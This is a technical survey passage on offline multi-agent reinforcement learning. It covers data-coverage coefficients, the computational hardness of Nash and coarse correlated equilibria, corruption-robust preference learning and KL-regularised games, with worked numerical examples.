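BCEL's functions take the whole joint action as input, which is a problem when there are many players. With ten players and two actions each, a full table for one such function has 1,024 entries per state, and log |F| grows in proportion to the number of entries. Good features for joint actions would help, as in PMVI. Zhang and colleagues also offer a variant they call V-type, which needs no features.

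The V-type variant models only the value g(s) of each state, so a record (s, a, r, s′) helps evaluate g under a policy π only to the extent that π would have played a. It therefore multiplies each squared Bellman error by π(a | s)/b(a | s), where b is the behaviour policy, which the learner has to know. This is importance sampling for a single step, so the weights don't grow with the length of the game.

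In the ten-player game, the number of unknown values per state falls from 1,024 to 1. The class of independent policies still adds about 20 per state, one for each action of each player, so the total complexity falls by a factor of about 50.

The bound can still grow with the product of the players' action counts, because it contains the largest weight, C_A, as a factor. It also contains a coefficient, C_S, for how well the log covers the states. If the log in the ten-player game is uniform, a policy that never randomises has C_A = 1,024. If the log is spread evenly over an equilibrium and its ten one-player deviations, C_A is 11. The variant avoids an exponentially large description of the game, but its bound is still large when the data mostly show irrelevant joint actions.

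Measuring action and state coverage separately can also make the data look worse than it is. Suppose a policy spends half its time in each of two states. The first state makes up 95% of the log, but only a tenth of those records contain the policy's action. The second makes up the other 5%, always with the policy's action. The joint coefficient is 10, set by the second state. The action coefficient C_A is also 10, because of the first state, and the state coefficient C_S is 10, because of the second, so their product is 100.

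For small tables, the V-type bound is close to SBSM's. The amount of data it requires is smaller by a factor of S, the number of states, but larger by a factor of H, the number of steps, so the two differences cancel when there are ten states and ten steps.

### What the computer has to do

The table shows the known methods for learning an equilibrium, or an optimal policy for a single agent, from a fixed dataset. "Fast" means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the tables or the number of features, actions and records.

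| Representation | One agent | Two players, zero-sum | Nash equilibrium with general payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small table | VI-LCB: fast | PNVI, VI-LCB-Game: fast | SBSM: search over policies |
| Linear rewards and transitions | PEVI: fast | PMVI: fast | BCEL: search over policies |
| General function class | PSPI: fast with a worst-case evaluation oracle | BCEL: search over policies | BCEL: search over policies |

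*Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes BCEL's search as a non-convex problem over joint actions and targets a CCE under special payoffs instead. BCEL's guarantee is information-theoretic, as is the guarantee for the single-agent search it builds on. For a single agent, PSPI replaces the search with rounds of worst-case evaluation and exponential weights, which raises the question of whether a similar method works for games.

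In zero-sum games, efficient computation at first looks possible. If BCEL adds the two players' gains instead of taking the larger one, its estimated gap splits into two parts, as SBSM's surrogate does. The row player picks the policy μ with the best pessimistic value against the worst-case reply, and the column player solves the mirror-image problem. Each player must still solve a max-min problem over a large policy class, but no-regret methods are designed for such problems.

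The difficulty is in how PSPI's proof adds up errors over rounds. Exponential weights guarantee that, at each state, the policies do nearly as well on average over rounds as any fixed comparison policy. PSPI's proof then averages over the states that the comparison policy visits. For a single agent, those states are the same in every round. In a game, the states that μ* visits also depend on the opponent. Each round uses the worst opponent for the current policy, so the weights on the states keep changing.

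Suppose that at some state the row player does worse than μ* by 1 in odd rounds and better by 1 in even rounds. The average shortfall is zero, which is all that exponential weights guarantee. But if the opponent steers the game to that state only in odd rounds, the average shortfall in actual play is 0.5 per round, no matter how many rounds are run. Running exponential weights over whole policies would avoid this problem, but it would need one weight per policy, and even the ten-state game has 10^30 policies.

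Jiang and Xie describe the same obstacle in robust control, where an adversary chooses the environment from a known set. The proof works if the adversary can change only the rewards, since the visited states then stay fixed, but not if the transitions can change too. Their 2025 survey leaves both this problem and the zero-sum game to future work. So an oracle-efficient method that needs only unilateral coverage remains an open problem for general function classes and the ordinary zero-sum objective. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that least-squares regression is enough for a game with a modified objective, which a later section covers.

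With general payoffs the obstacle is more fundamental. Exponential weights lead only to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), not to a Nash equilibrium as in zero-sum games. This happens even with one state, where the problem of shifting weights can't arise.

A better update rule wouldn't help either, unless PPAD = P. The earlier reduction, which showed that a regression oracle doesn't help, also applies to PSPI's oracle. This is because in a one-state game with a full table of functions, finding the worst-case value of a given policy is a small convex problem that can be solved quickly without an oracle. This kind of argument doesn't rule out a fast method for zero-sum games, where the one-state problem is easy.

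## Is it easier to learn a correlated equilibrium instead?

It is easier if the game is known, because a computer can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in polynomial time even with unrestricted payoffs. A learner that only needs a CCE therefore avoids the PPAD-hardness behind the policy searches of SBSM and BCEL. Learning a CCE from a log that covers only part of the game is harder, and no fast general method seems to exist yet.

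### Computing a CCE of a known game

In a one-step game, the unknowns are the probabilities π(a) of the joint actions. The distribution π is a CCE if, for every player i and every action a_i′ of that player,

Σ_a π(a) · r_i(a_i′, a_−i) ≤ Σ_a π(a) · r_i(a)

The left side is what player i would earn by always playing a_i′ while the others follow the mediator, and the right side is what i earns by following too. Both sides are linear in π, so a linear program can find a CCE. For two sellers with 100 prices each, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 200 of these constraints. A Nash equilibrium adds the condition that π is a product of two independent strategies, which isn't linear. The program can also find the CCE with the highest total payoff. In the earlier game with the mediator's coin, that CCE is to play (U, L) every time, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.75.

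For 20 players with two actions each, the linear program has about a million unknowns, one for each joint action. In no-regret play, each player instead keeps one weight for each of their own actions. The average of their joint strategies over all rounds is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), with error at most the largest average regret of any player.

Backward induction extends both methods to Markov games, with a CCE at each state in place of the zero-sum solution. Any CCE at a state will do, because no player can gain by deviating later, so the payoffs one step earlier are correct. Players can also learn by self-play across the whole game, and the gap then falls at a rate of log T/T after T rounds, according to *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025).

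### What the players give up

The players need a mediator, or some other shared source of randomness, every time they play. In this game, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0.9, 1 |

Suppose a mediator flips a fair coin to choose between (U, L) and (D, R). Following the advice earns the row player 0.95 and the column player 1. A row player who ignored it could get at most 0.55, by always playing M, and a column player who ignored it would get 0.5. This joint distribution is therefore a CCE. If the players flipped separate coins instead, both payoffs would halve, as in the earlier coin game.

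Under the mediator's advice, the row player plays D half the time, although M gives a payoff 0.1 higher whatever the column player does. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a CCE can include such a dominated action, because a player has to decide whether to ignore the advice before hearing it. Here, the row player would lose more by ignoring all of it than by sometimes playing D. This is possible only if the player has at least three actions, since with two, always playing the better one would beat any advice that sometimes recommended the worse one.

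Exponential weights would phase D out, since D's total payoff falls another 0.1 behind M's every round. A linear program could return an equilibrium that uses D. Adding the constraints of the stricter correlated equilibrium, in which players hear their advice before deciding whether to follow it, prevents this. In the sellers' game, that raises the number of constraints per seller from 100 to 9,900.

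### Why a partial log makes it harder

If the log covers every joint action at every state, it is easy to learn a CCE by estimating the whole game and running backward induction on the estimates. This takes a lot of data, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

With partial coverage, the learner needs an upper bound on the payoff each player could get by deviating and a lower bound on their payoff under the candidate policy. In a one-step game, the difference between these bounds, summed over players, is a convex function of π, so a computer can minimise it quickly, and SBSM's argument that the policy minimising this surrogate has a small gap still applies.

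With more steps, both bounds also depend on how the players will act later. This keeps SBSM from working backwards, since a choice that looks fine at a later state may leave no well-covered play for the first step.

Suppose two players each choose Go or Quit in the first round. If both go, they reach a second round in which each picks Risky or Safe. Safe earns 0.6 whatever the other player does. Risky earns 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. If only one player quits, the game ends with 0.9 for the quitter and 0.5 for the other. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the log has unlimited records of everything except both players quitting.

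Going and then playing Risky is an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1. The log contains every one-player deviation from it, so unilateral coverage holds, and the learner could prove from the log that the gap is zero.

A learner working backwards can miss it. In the second round, (Risky, Risky) and (Safe, Safe) are both exact equilibria. No-regret players who start from even odds move towards Safe, because it earns 0.6 and Risky earns 0.5 on average. The second round is then worth only 0.6, so each player would rather quit for 0.9. If one player quits, the other might gain up to 0.5 by quitting too, since the log doesn't include the payoff when both quit. If both quit, each might gain 0.5 by going. For any mixture of the four joint actions, the estimated gap (the difference between the upper and lower bounds, summed over both players) is at least 0.5, and more data won't reduce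 it.

Here the learner could try both second-round equilibria, but the number of combinations multiplies when there are many states. Players who learn online don't have this problem, since they could both quit once and see what happens. This helps explain why online methods do so well on CCEs. One of them, V-learning, runs a no-regret learner for each player at each state. Cui and Du note that the number of samples online methods need grows only with the size of the largest action set of any one player, not with the number of joint actions.

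Cui and Du listed a fast offline method for correlated equilibria and CCEs as an open problem in 2022. Zhang and colleagues did so again in 2023, "even in the tabular setting", because BCEL's guarantee for CCEs relies on the same search over policies as its guarantee for Nash equilibria. They suggested adapting V-learning but thought this might need new ideas. No general solution seems to have appeared since. GAMD, from *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, is fast but covers only one-step games with a modified objective, which the next section discusses.

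### Learning from partly corrupted preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* comes closest to an answer for games with several steps. It claims to find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in quasi-polynomial time from data with unilateral coverage, but the proof of this theorem has a gap.

The setting is a linear Markov game with n players, H steps and d known features. The log has no rewards. Each of its m records contains two complete plays of the game and a label for each player showing which play that player preferred. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a player prefers the play with the higher total reward depends on the difference between the two totals. For a difference of 1, that probability is 73%. An attacker who has seen the whole log may have rewritten a fraction ρ of the records in any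 way.

All three of the paper's algorithms follow the same pipeline:

1. **Estimate the rewards.** Fit each player's rewards to the labels by a trimmed logistic regression, which limits the influence of records that fit badly.
2. **Estimate the values.** Work backwards with a regression method that tolerates corrupted records. This gives a low estimate of what a joint policy pays each player and a high estimate of the best deviation.
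3. **Minimise the estimated gap.** Output the joint policy for which the high and low estimates are closest, summed over players.

Step 1 is harder under unilateral coverage because very different rewards can fit the labels equally well. The algorithm therefore uses T₁ steps of gradient ascent to search for the plausible rewards that make the gap largest. The true gradient depends on an equilibrium that is not yet known, so the algorithm instead uses the average difference in features between the two groups of recorded plays. This estimate is biased but good enough under the coverage assumption.

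In the table, T is the number of rounds of no-regret play, and the bounds leave out coverage coefficients and logarithmic factors. Each method also has a sampling error that falls as 1/√m.

| Target | What the data must cover | Gap caused by corruption | Extra term | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Every direction in feature space | n·H·ρ^(1−o(1)) | None | Scores every joint policy |
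| Nash | One equilibrium and its one-player deviations | n·H^(5/2)·d^(3/4)·√ρ | None | Scores every joint policy |
| CCE | One equilibrium and its one-player deviations | n·H^(5/2)·d^(3/4)·√ρ | n²·H/T | Quasi-polynomial |

With 1% of the records corrupted, ρ is 0.01 and √ρ is 0.1, so the corruption term in the bound is about ten times larger under weaker coverage. It is not known whether the square root is necessary. The bounds are also loose. The full theorem for the first row multiplies ρ by a factor that grows as e^H, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. In the other two rows, with three players, ten steps and 40 features, the bound gives no useful guarantee unless fewer than about one record in 1,600 is corrupt, even if the constants and coverage factors are all 1.

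The CCE algorithm replaces the search over joint policies with a single backward pass. At each state, the players run Optimistic Hedge on the estimated matrix game for T rounds, and the average of their joint play becomes the recommendation. Optimistic Hedge is exponential weights with the latest round's payoffs counted twice, on the guess that the next round will be similar. When every player uses it, each player's total regret grows only as log⁴ T instead of √T. At 10,000 rounds, however, log⁴ T is about 7,200, while √T is 100. Ignoring constants, the log⁴ T bound is smaller only beyond about 200 billion rounds, though actual play may converge much sooner.

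The running time is quasi-polynomial because of the term (nd)^log(1/ρ). This term doesn't contain T, so it appears to come from handling the corruption rather than from finding the equilibrium. With n = 3 players and d = 40 features, it is about 4 × 10^9 at 1% corruption and 2 × 10^14 at 0.1%.

If the theorem holds, it nearly answers the question from 2022, because tabular games are a special case of linear ones. But the proof has a flaw in how it uses Optimistic Hedge. The regret lemma shows that the output nearly minimises the estimated gap at each state with later play held fixed, but the proof treats the output as nearly minimising the estimated gap over all complete joint policies. These differ in the game with the Go and Quit actions. Once the players have settled on Safe, every first-round choice has an estimated gap of at least 0.5, while the best complete policy has an estimated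 gap of zero. Unless someone repairs that step, the theorem doesn't settle whether a fast offline method exists. The paper also leaves experiments to future work.

### CCEs that are hard to compute even in a known game

Backward induction gives the players a separate recommendation for each state and step, drawn anew each time. A CCE can be much harder to find if the recommendations are given in other ways.

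| Form of the advice | Known game |
|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each state, may change with time | Polynomial time |
| Drawn afresh at each state, never changes with time | PPAD-complete in discounted games |
| One complete joint policy drawn from a short list at the start | No polynomial-time method in general |
| Complete policy shown to each player in advance | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |

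**Stationary advice.** A discounted game never ends, so advice that changes with time needs a separate table for every step, while a stationary policy needs only one. With rewards of at most 1 per step, 44 tables are enough to keep the loss below 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, but about 9,200 are needed at 0.999.

Earlier papers proved that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-complete even for two players. Their proofs use games in which only one player acts at each state. A mediator who draws fresh advice at every state then has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so every such CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to compute.

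That left open whether the hardness came only from this collapse. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it doesn't. In their games, one player controls every transition but both players affect the rewards, so the mediator still has actions to coordinate. The problem is PPAD-complete even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor.

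Their proof turns a logic circuit into a game with a state for each variable. The player who doesn't control transitions earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and so copies it. In the basic version, the controller's action doesn't affect its immediate reward, so the controller chooses based only on where the game goes next. The proof chooses the destinations so that the best choice at each state obeys the circuit's gates.

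This holds at a constant target gap if the equilibrium condition applies at every state. If the condition applies only from the start of the game, hardness at a constant gap depends on a hypothesis called PCP-for-PPAD. This hypothesis is a version of the conjecture by Babichenko and colleagues for which OpenAI has announced a proof, so it may hold. Hardness at gaps that shrink as the game grows requires no extra hypothesis.

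The result also limits offline learning, because the earlier reduction from a known game to a dataset works here too. BCEL outputs stationary policies for discounted games, but no polynomial-time offline learner can always output a stationary CCE unless PPAD problems have fast, possibly randomised, algorithms. The open question from 2023 therefore only makes sense for learners whose policies may change with time or depend on the past.

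A sparse CCE is a mixture of a small number of complete policy profiles, with the players acting independently within each profile. Independent no-regret learning produces such a mixture if each player updates a whole policy after every episode. Foster and colleagues proved that computing a sparse CCE is hard in general. Their result doesn't apply to the CCE from backward induction, which isn't sparse. With 10,000 rounds of play at each of 100 combinations of state and step, this CCE can mix as many as 10^400 complete profiles.

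This rules out the most obvious multiplayer version of PSPI, the fast single-agent method. PSPI draws one policy from its list at the start of each episode. If every player ran it and the result were always a CCE, they would have computed a sparse CCE.

For games with a fixed length of H steps, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* gives an algorithm whose gap falls as T^(−3/(3H+1)) after T episodes. With ten steps, halving the gap takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. In discounted games, quasi-polynomial time is enough, and the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, assuming ETH for PPAD. The paper's version of that assumption has been refuted, but the conclusion should still hold because Rubinstein's weaker version also rules out polynomial time.

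Single-controller games are an exception. Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning efficiently finds a CCE in these games if the players may draw one shared random number at the start and use it to pick complete policies. Finding a CCE is hard only if the recommended actions must be drawn anew at each state.

A traffic coordinator might give each autonomous car its whole route policy before departure. The car could then read the advice for later junctions before deciding whether to follow any of it. Anagnostides and colleagues study the equilibrium this requires, the normal-form correlated equilibrium. It is stricter than a CCE, and ordinary backward induction doesn't find it.

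In their example, player 1 can stop and take 1.25 or enter a second round. There the players earn (2, 1) if both choose B, (1, 2) if both choose S, and nothing otherwise. If a fair coin decides whether both play B or both play S, player 1 earns 1.5 on average, so backward induction leads player 1 to enter. But if player 1 sees that the coin came up S before deciding whether to enter, entering would earn only 1, so stopping is better.

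They choose, at each state, a correlated equilibrium in which every recommendation a player might receive has the same expected payoff. A player then learns nothing useful by looking ahead. The algorithm finds these equilibria by trying a grid of payoffs and solving a linear program for each. It runs in time S·(AH/ε)^O(n), where A is the largest number of actions. With two actions, ten steps and a target gap of 0.1, AH/ε is 200. If the exponent is just n, the factor per state is 40,000 for two players and about 10^23 for ten.

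If the advice at different states is independent, the problem is PPAD-hard with many players, even in two-step games with two actions each, so faster methods for that case are unlikely. With three players, it is PPAD-hard only when the target gap is exponentially small.

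## Do regularised objectives or special payoffs remove the computational obstacle?

They do in some games. If each player incurs a penalty for straying from a reference policy, plain regression and self-play can solve one-step zero-sum games, and the error can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n for n records. With general payoffs, the penalty makes an equilibrium easy to compute only if it is heavy enough to keep the players very close to the reference policy. Special payoffs can help more. If a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategy, simple updates lead to a Nash equilibrium.

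### The KL-regularised game

Each player i has a reference policy ref_i, which the learner knows. It could be the policy that produced the log. The usual measure of straying from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_i ‖ ref_i) = Σ_a π_i(a) · log( π_i(a) / ref_i(a) )

The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if π_i uses an action that the reference never uses. In the regularised game, player i maximises the expected payoff minus 1/η times this divergence. A small η heavily penalises departures from the reference, and a very large η almost restores the ordinary game.

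Suppose the other players' strategies are fixed and action a earns q(a) on average. Player i's best response is then

π_i(a) ∝ ref_i(a) · exp(η · q(a))

which is a softmax weighted by the reference, the same form as PSPI's update. If the reference is a fair coin and one action earns 0.5 more than the other, raising η from 1 to 10 raises the better action's share from 62% to 99%.

A regularised equilibrium differs from an ordinary one, but it gets closer as η grows. If the reference is uniform over A actions, the divergence is at most log A, so no player can gain more than (log A)/η in ordinary payoff by switching. The table shows this for the earlier zero-sum game, which pays the row player 1 at (U, L), ½ at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. In that game's ordinary equilibrium, the row player chooses U and the column player chooses L, each with probability 1/3.

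| η | Row plays U | Column plays L | Ordinary gap | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 39% | 30% | 0.043 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 0.0046 | 0.014 |

The penalty curves each player's objective, so any strategy has exactly one best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this makes the equilibrium unique for every η. With general payoffs, uniqueness needs a small η. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two players keep replying to each other. If one player's probabilities change by a total of d, the other's expected payoffs change by at most d/2, and the softmax reply changes by at most ηd/2. If η is below 2, these changes shrink every round and play converges to a single equilibrium. At η = 1, each reply at least halves the distance to that equilibrium.

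The limit of 2 cannot be raised. Suppose both players earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise, and the reference is a fair coin. Up to η = 2, the only regularised equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins. At η = 3 there are two more, one where both players show heads 93% of the time and one where both show tails 93% of the time.

A heavy penalty makes even general-sum games easy to solve, but the solution may be useless for the original game. At η = 2, the error bound of (log A)/η exceeds the payoff range once each player has eight actions. With a light penalty, the problem is PPAD-hard again, because an algorithm that was fast for every η would also find accurate equilibria of ordinary games.

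### Zero-sum games without pessimism

*Beyond Pessimism* studies two-player zero-sum games with one step and a context, which is a state that chance picks and the players can't influence. Its first algorithm fits the payoff function by least squares and then solves the regularised game with the fitted payoffs. It subtracts no bonus and builds no version space. Under unilateral coverage with coefficient C, the regularised gap, which is the equilibrium gap with the penalties included, is at most of order

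(η + η³) · C · log|G| / n

where G is a finite class of functions that contains the true payoff function.

The 1/n rate comes from the curvature. Suppose a single agent has two actions worth 0.50 and 0.52, and sampling noise swaps the two estimates. An unregularised agent picks the wrong action and loses 0.02. A regularised agent with η = 1 and a fair-coin reference shifts its probabilities slightly the wrong way, and its penalised payoff falls by 0.0002. Halving the estimation errors halves the unregularised agent's loss and quarters the regularised agent's loss. Since estimation errors shrink as 1/√n, the regularised agent's loss shrinks as 1/n.

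The loss from playing any strategy π instead of the best response equals 1/η times the KL divergence between the two. For two softmax strategies, that divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference in their exponents. If the payoff estimates are off by at most e, the exponents are off by at most ηe, so the loss is at most ηe²/2.

With two players, both strategies shift, because the fitted game has a different equilibrium, π̂. The proof has to show that π̂ stays close to the true equilibrium, π*, even though the dataset may cover π̂ poorly. The penalty pulls the players back towards π*, while errors in the fitted payoffs push them away. Part of this push comes from errors in what each action earns against an opponent who plays π*. The rest comes from errors at joint actions where both players have moved away from π*, and it cancels. Because the game is zero-sum, an error that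 makes the row player's move look better makes the column player's move look worse by the same amount.

Only the first part remains, so the players' probabilities move by a total of at most 2ηE, where E is the largest error in the expected payoff of any action against π*. Unilateral coverage controls these errors. Squaring the movement and multiplying by η gives the η³ in the bound.

An earlier method reached only the slower rate. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, studied logs of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the one a judge preferred. Preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so a prompt may have no best response. They therefore look for an equilibrium between two language models that compete to write the preferred response. Their algorithm keeps every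 preference function that fits the log and picks the policy with the best worst case over those functions and all rival policies. The shortfall is at most of order √(C · log|P| / n), where P is the class of preference functions and C again measures coverage.

The pessimistic proof leaves one error term, the amount by which the worst-case function underestimates the payoff of π*. This term is proportional to the estimation error rather than its square, so it falls only as 1/√n. Unlike the newer bound, it doesn't grow with η.

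### Self-play that settles down

The fitted game still has to be solved. *Beyond Pessimism* does this with T rounds of self-play, starting from the reference. In round t, each player computes the average payoff f_t(a) of every action against the opponent's current strategy and updates to

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−w) · ref(a)^w · exp(w · η · f_t(a)), with w = 2/(t + 2)

for the row player, and with a minus sign in the exponent for the column player. Multiplying these updates out shows that each new strategy is the softmax best response to a weighted average of the opponent's earlier strategies, with the weights rising steadily towards the latest round.

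The pull towards the reference damps the cycling of ordinary no-regret play, so the last strategies converge and the players don't need to store an average. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the optimisation error after T rounds is at most 24η/√(T + 1). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore takes about 58,000 rounds at η = 1 and about 30 million at η = 23. Each round multiplies the payoff table by the two strategies, so if each player has ten actions, even 30 million rounds take only a few billion operations per context.

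### The reference replaces the bonus

Without the bonus, caution about rarely recorded actions has to come from the reference. In the earlier one-step log, action A appears 1,000 times with an average reward of 0.6, and action B appears twice with an average of 1.0. Suppose the reference plays each action as often as the log does. At η = 1, the agent plays B only 0.3% of the time. This protection disappears as η grows, because the factor exp(0.4η) in B's favour eventually outweighs the 500-to-1 odds against it. B becomes more likely than A at about η = 15.5, and the agent plays B 95% of the time at η = 23.

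The penalty doesn't get around the impossibility result for unilateral coverage either. A softmax gives positive probability to every action that the reference allows, so one-player deviations from a regularised equilibrium reach every joint action made up of those actions, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. If the payoffs are an unrestricted table and the reference is uniform, the log has to include every joint action. In the case with ten actions per player and a non-random equilibrium without the penalty, adding the penalty raises the number of joint actions required from 19 to 100.

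The pair of games that Cui and Du used for that result shows why. The payoff missing from the log is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. With a uniform reference, the column player always plays b₁ with positive probability, so the missing payoff affects the row player's equilibrium strategy. The two games therefore have different regularised equilibria, and an algorithm can't tell from the log which game it came from.

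### More than one step

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the approach to games with H steps. Its method, ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium), works backwards from the last step. At each step it adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the next state, fits these sums by least squares, and solves the regularised matrix game at each state it needs. The value of that game, including the penalties, becomes the state's estimated value when the method moves to the previous step.

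A second method, SOS-MD (Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent), replaces the exact solution with T rounds of the self-play described above. Its only oracle is least-squares regression, once per step. That would make it an oracle-efficient method for general function classes in zero-sum games, which the ordinary objective lacks. The stated bound on its regularised gap is of order

η · H⁴ / √T + (η · H⁵ + η³ · H⁹) · C · log|Q| / n

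where Q is a class of value functions that satisfies completeness.

The theorem comes with a condition on η, however, and almost nothing meets it. Rearranged, the condition is

η + log(1/p_min) ≤ 1/(4H²)

where p_min is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any action. If the reference mixes two actions anywhere, p_min is at most ½ and the logarithm is at least 0.69, while the right-hand side is never more than 0.25. So the condition excludes every reference that randomises. A reference that never randomises can satisfy it, but then the penalty for any other action is infinite, and the players have nothing to choose.

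It looks possible to remove the logarithm from the proof's condition on η. The proof allows for a penalty as large as log(1/p_min)/η at each step, but a softmax strategy's penalty never exceeds the range of the payoffs it is computed from, however small p_min is. Even without the logarithm, though, the condition would require η ≤ 1/400 in a ten-step game. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the probability of the best action at a state could then rise from 50% to at most 50.6%. The reference strategy is already almost an equilibrium of the regularised game at that η. Against an opponent who follows it, a player could gain at most 0.12 out of a possible 10 by deviating, after the penalty, and this bound can be computed without any data.

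### Coverage that the learner can check

Unilateral coverage depends on an equilibrium that the learner doesn't know. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, replace it with reference-anchored coverage. The log has to cover what happens when one player does anything at all while the others follow the reference:

C_ref = max over players i, deviations π_i, contexts x and joint actions a of d(π_i, ref_−i) / d_data

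Here d is how often the context and joint action occur under that deviation, and d_data is how often they occur in the log. The learner knows the reference, so it can estimate C_ref from the log. If every player in the log chose independently and uniformly among ten actions, and the reference is that same policy, C_ref is 10 for any number of players.

The condition is still demanding if the log comes from another policy. With Gemma-7B-it as the source of data for training a smaller language model, Gemma-2B-it, Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the two over 15,000 prompts. The divergence is an average log-ratio, so a typical response was about 10^198 times likelier under one model than under the other. They concluded that coverage coefficients probably become extremely large in realistic cases like this.

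Reference-anchored coverage doesn't depend on the equilibrium, so the error bound has to account for the distance between the equilibrium and the reference. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a softmax best response never plays an action more than e^η times as often as the reference does. With m players, one player's opponents can therefore play a joint action up to exp(η(m − 1)) times as often as the reference does.

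### General payoffs

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* uses this condition for one-step games with any payoffs. Its method GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium) fits each player's payoffs by least squares and then asks an oracle for a regularised Nash equilibrium of the fitted game. The regularised gap is at most of order

m · η · exp(ηm) · C_ref · log|Q| / n

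The zero-sum argument doesn't apply because errors cancel within each player's own gap rather than between players. That gap is the true value of the player's best deviation minus the true value of the learned strategy, and the learner can misjudge both. In the fitted game, the learned strategy is the best response. Since the players act independently, both values average the payoff errors over the same joint actions. The errors enter with opposite signs, which leaves only squared terms.

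GANE therefore gives a fast rate for data, but its oracle has to do the hard computation. The second method in the paper, GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), avoids the oracle by using self-play. Each player repeatedly plays the softmax best response to the average of the others' past play, and the output is the mixture of all T rounds. This finds a CCE of the regularised game, with an error of order

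m · η · log T / T + m · √(exp(ηm) · C_ref · log|Q| / n)

The rate in n returns to 1/√n because a CCE coordinates the players' actions. If a mediator flips a coin between (U, L) and (D, R), and the fit overestimates the payoff at (D, R) by e, the learner overestimates the payoff from following the mediator by e/2. Its estimate for always playing U is correct, since that deviation never reaches (D, R). The e/2 error therefore doesn't cancel, and the loss is proportional to e, not e².

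GAMD needs no table of joint actions in one-step games, but CCEs are harder to compute in games with several steps, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Converting back to the ordinary gap

These fast rates are for the regularised gap. If staying near the reference is part of the goal, as it often is when developers fine-tune a language model, that is the right measure. To find an equilibrium of the original game, the learner also has to make η large enough that the penalty hardly matters. With uniform references, the ordinary gap is at most

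regularised gap + m · (log A) / η

If each player has ten actions and we allow 0.1 per player for the penalty, η must be about 23. With two players, GANE's factor exp(ηm) is then about 10^20. The proof requires only exp(η(m − 1)), which is still about 10^10.

Both numbers are far larger than they need to be. A probability can't exceed 1, so no strategy plays an action more than ten times as often as a uniform reference over ten actions. The factor is therefore at most A^(m−1), which is 10 for two players, and GANE's bound holds with this number in place of the exponential. The factor can still grow exponentially with the number of players. For 20 players with two actions each and a uniform log, C_ref is 2 and the factor is at most 2^19. Their product is 2^20, or about a million, the same as the ordinary unilateral coefficient for that log and an equilibrium that never randomises, so measuring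 coverage against the reference has only moved the exponential dependence from the coefficient to the factor.

The 1/n rate is also lost in the conversion to the ordinary gap. Halving the ordinary gap requires doubling η and halving the regularised gap. GANE's bound, with the factor capped, is proportional to η/n, so this takes four times as many records, the same as for methods without a penalty. No analysis could do better in general, because the lower bound that Yan and colleagues proved for zero-sum games requires on the order of 1/ε² records for an ordinary gap of ε. Any 1/n bound on the regularised gap must therefore grow at least in proportion to η.

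The zero-sum bound in *Beyond Pessimism* grows as η³, so halving the ordinary gap takes 16 times as many records. Ignoring constants and coverage, this bound is smaller than a plain 1/√n bound only when n exceeds about η⁶, which is 148 million records at η = 23. The pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues has no factor of η, so it converts to a bound on the ordinary gap without loss.

The table compares the methods. The last column assumes uniform references, fixed coverage coefficients and a capped factor for GANE and GAMD.

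| Method | Game and target | Regularised gap | What the computer must solve | Data to halve the ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | One step, zero-sum, Nash | 1/√n | Worst case over all fitting preference functions | 4 times |
| *Beyond Pessimism* | One step, zero-sum, Nash | (η + η³)/n | Regression and self-play | 16 times |
| GANE | One step, any payoffs, Nash | η/n | Regression and a Nash oracle | 4 times |
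| GAMD | One step, any payoffs, CCE | 1/√n | Regression and self-play | 4 times |
| SOS-MD | Many steps, zero-sum, Nash | 1/n, if η meets the condition | Regression and self-play | No guarantee |

So the penalty's main benefit in zero-sum games is simpler algorithms, which use regression and self-play instead of bonuses and version spaces. But they need more data and wider coverage when the target is an ordinary equilibrium.

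### Games with a potential

Special payoffs can remove the computational obstacle where the penalty can't. In a potential game, one function Φ of the joint policy tracks every player's incentives. When any player switches strategy alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff does. A game in which all players receive the same payoff is the simplest example, with Φ equal to that payoff. An α-potential game allows a discrepancy of up to α:

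| (change in player i's payoff) − (change in Φ) | ≤ α

for every player and every switch. If two players' payoffs each stay within 0.01 of a common payoff, for instance, α is at most 0.02.

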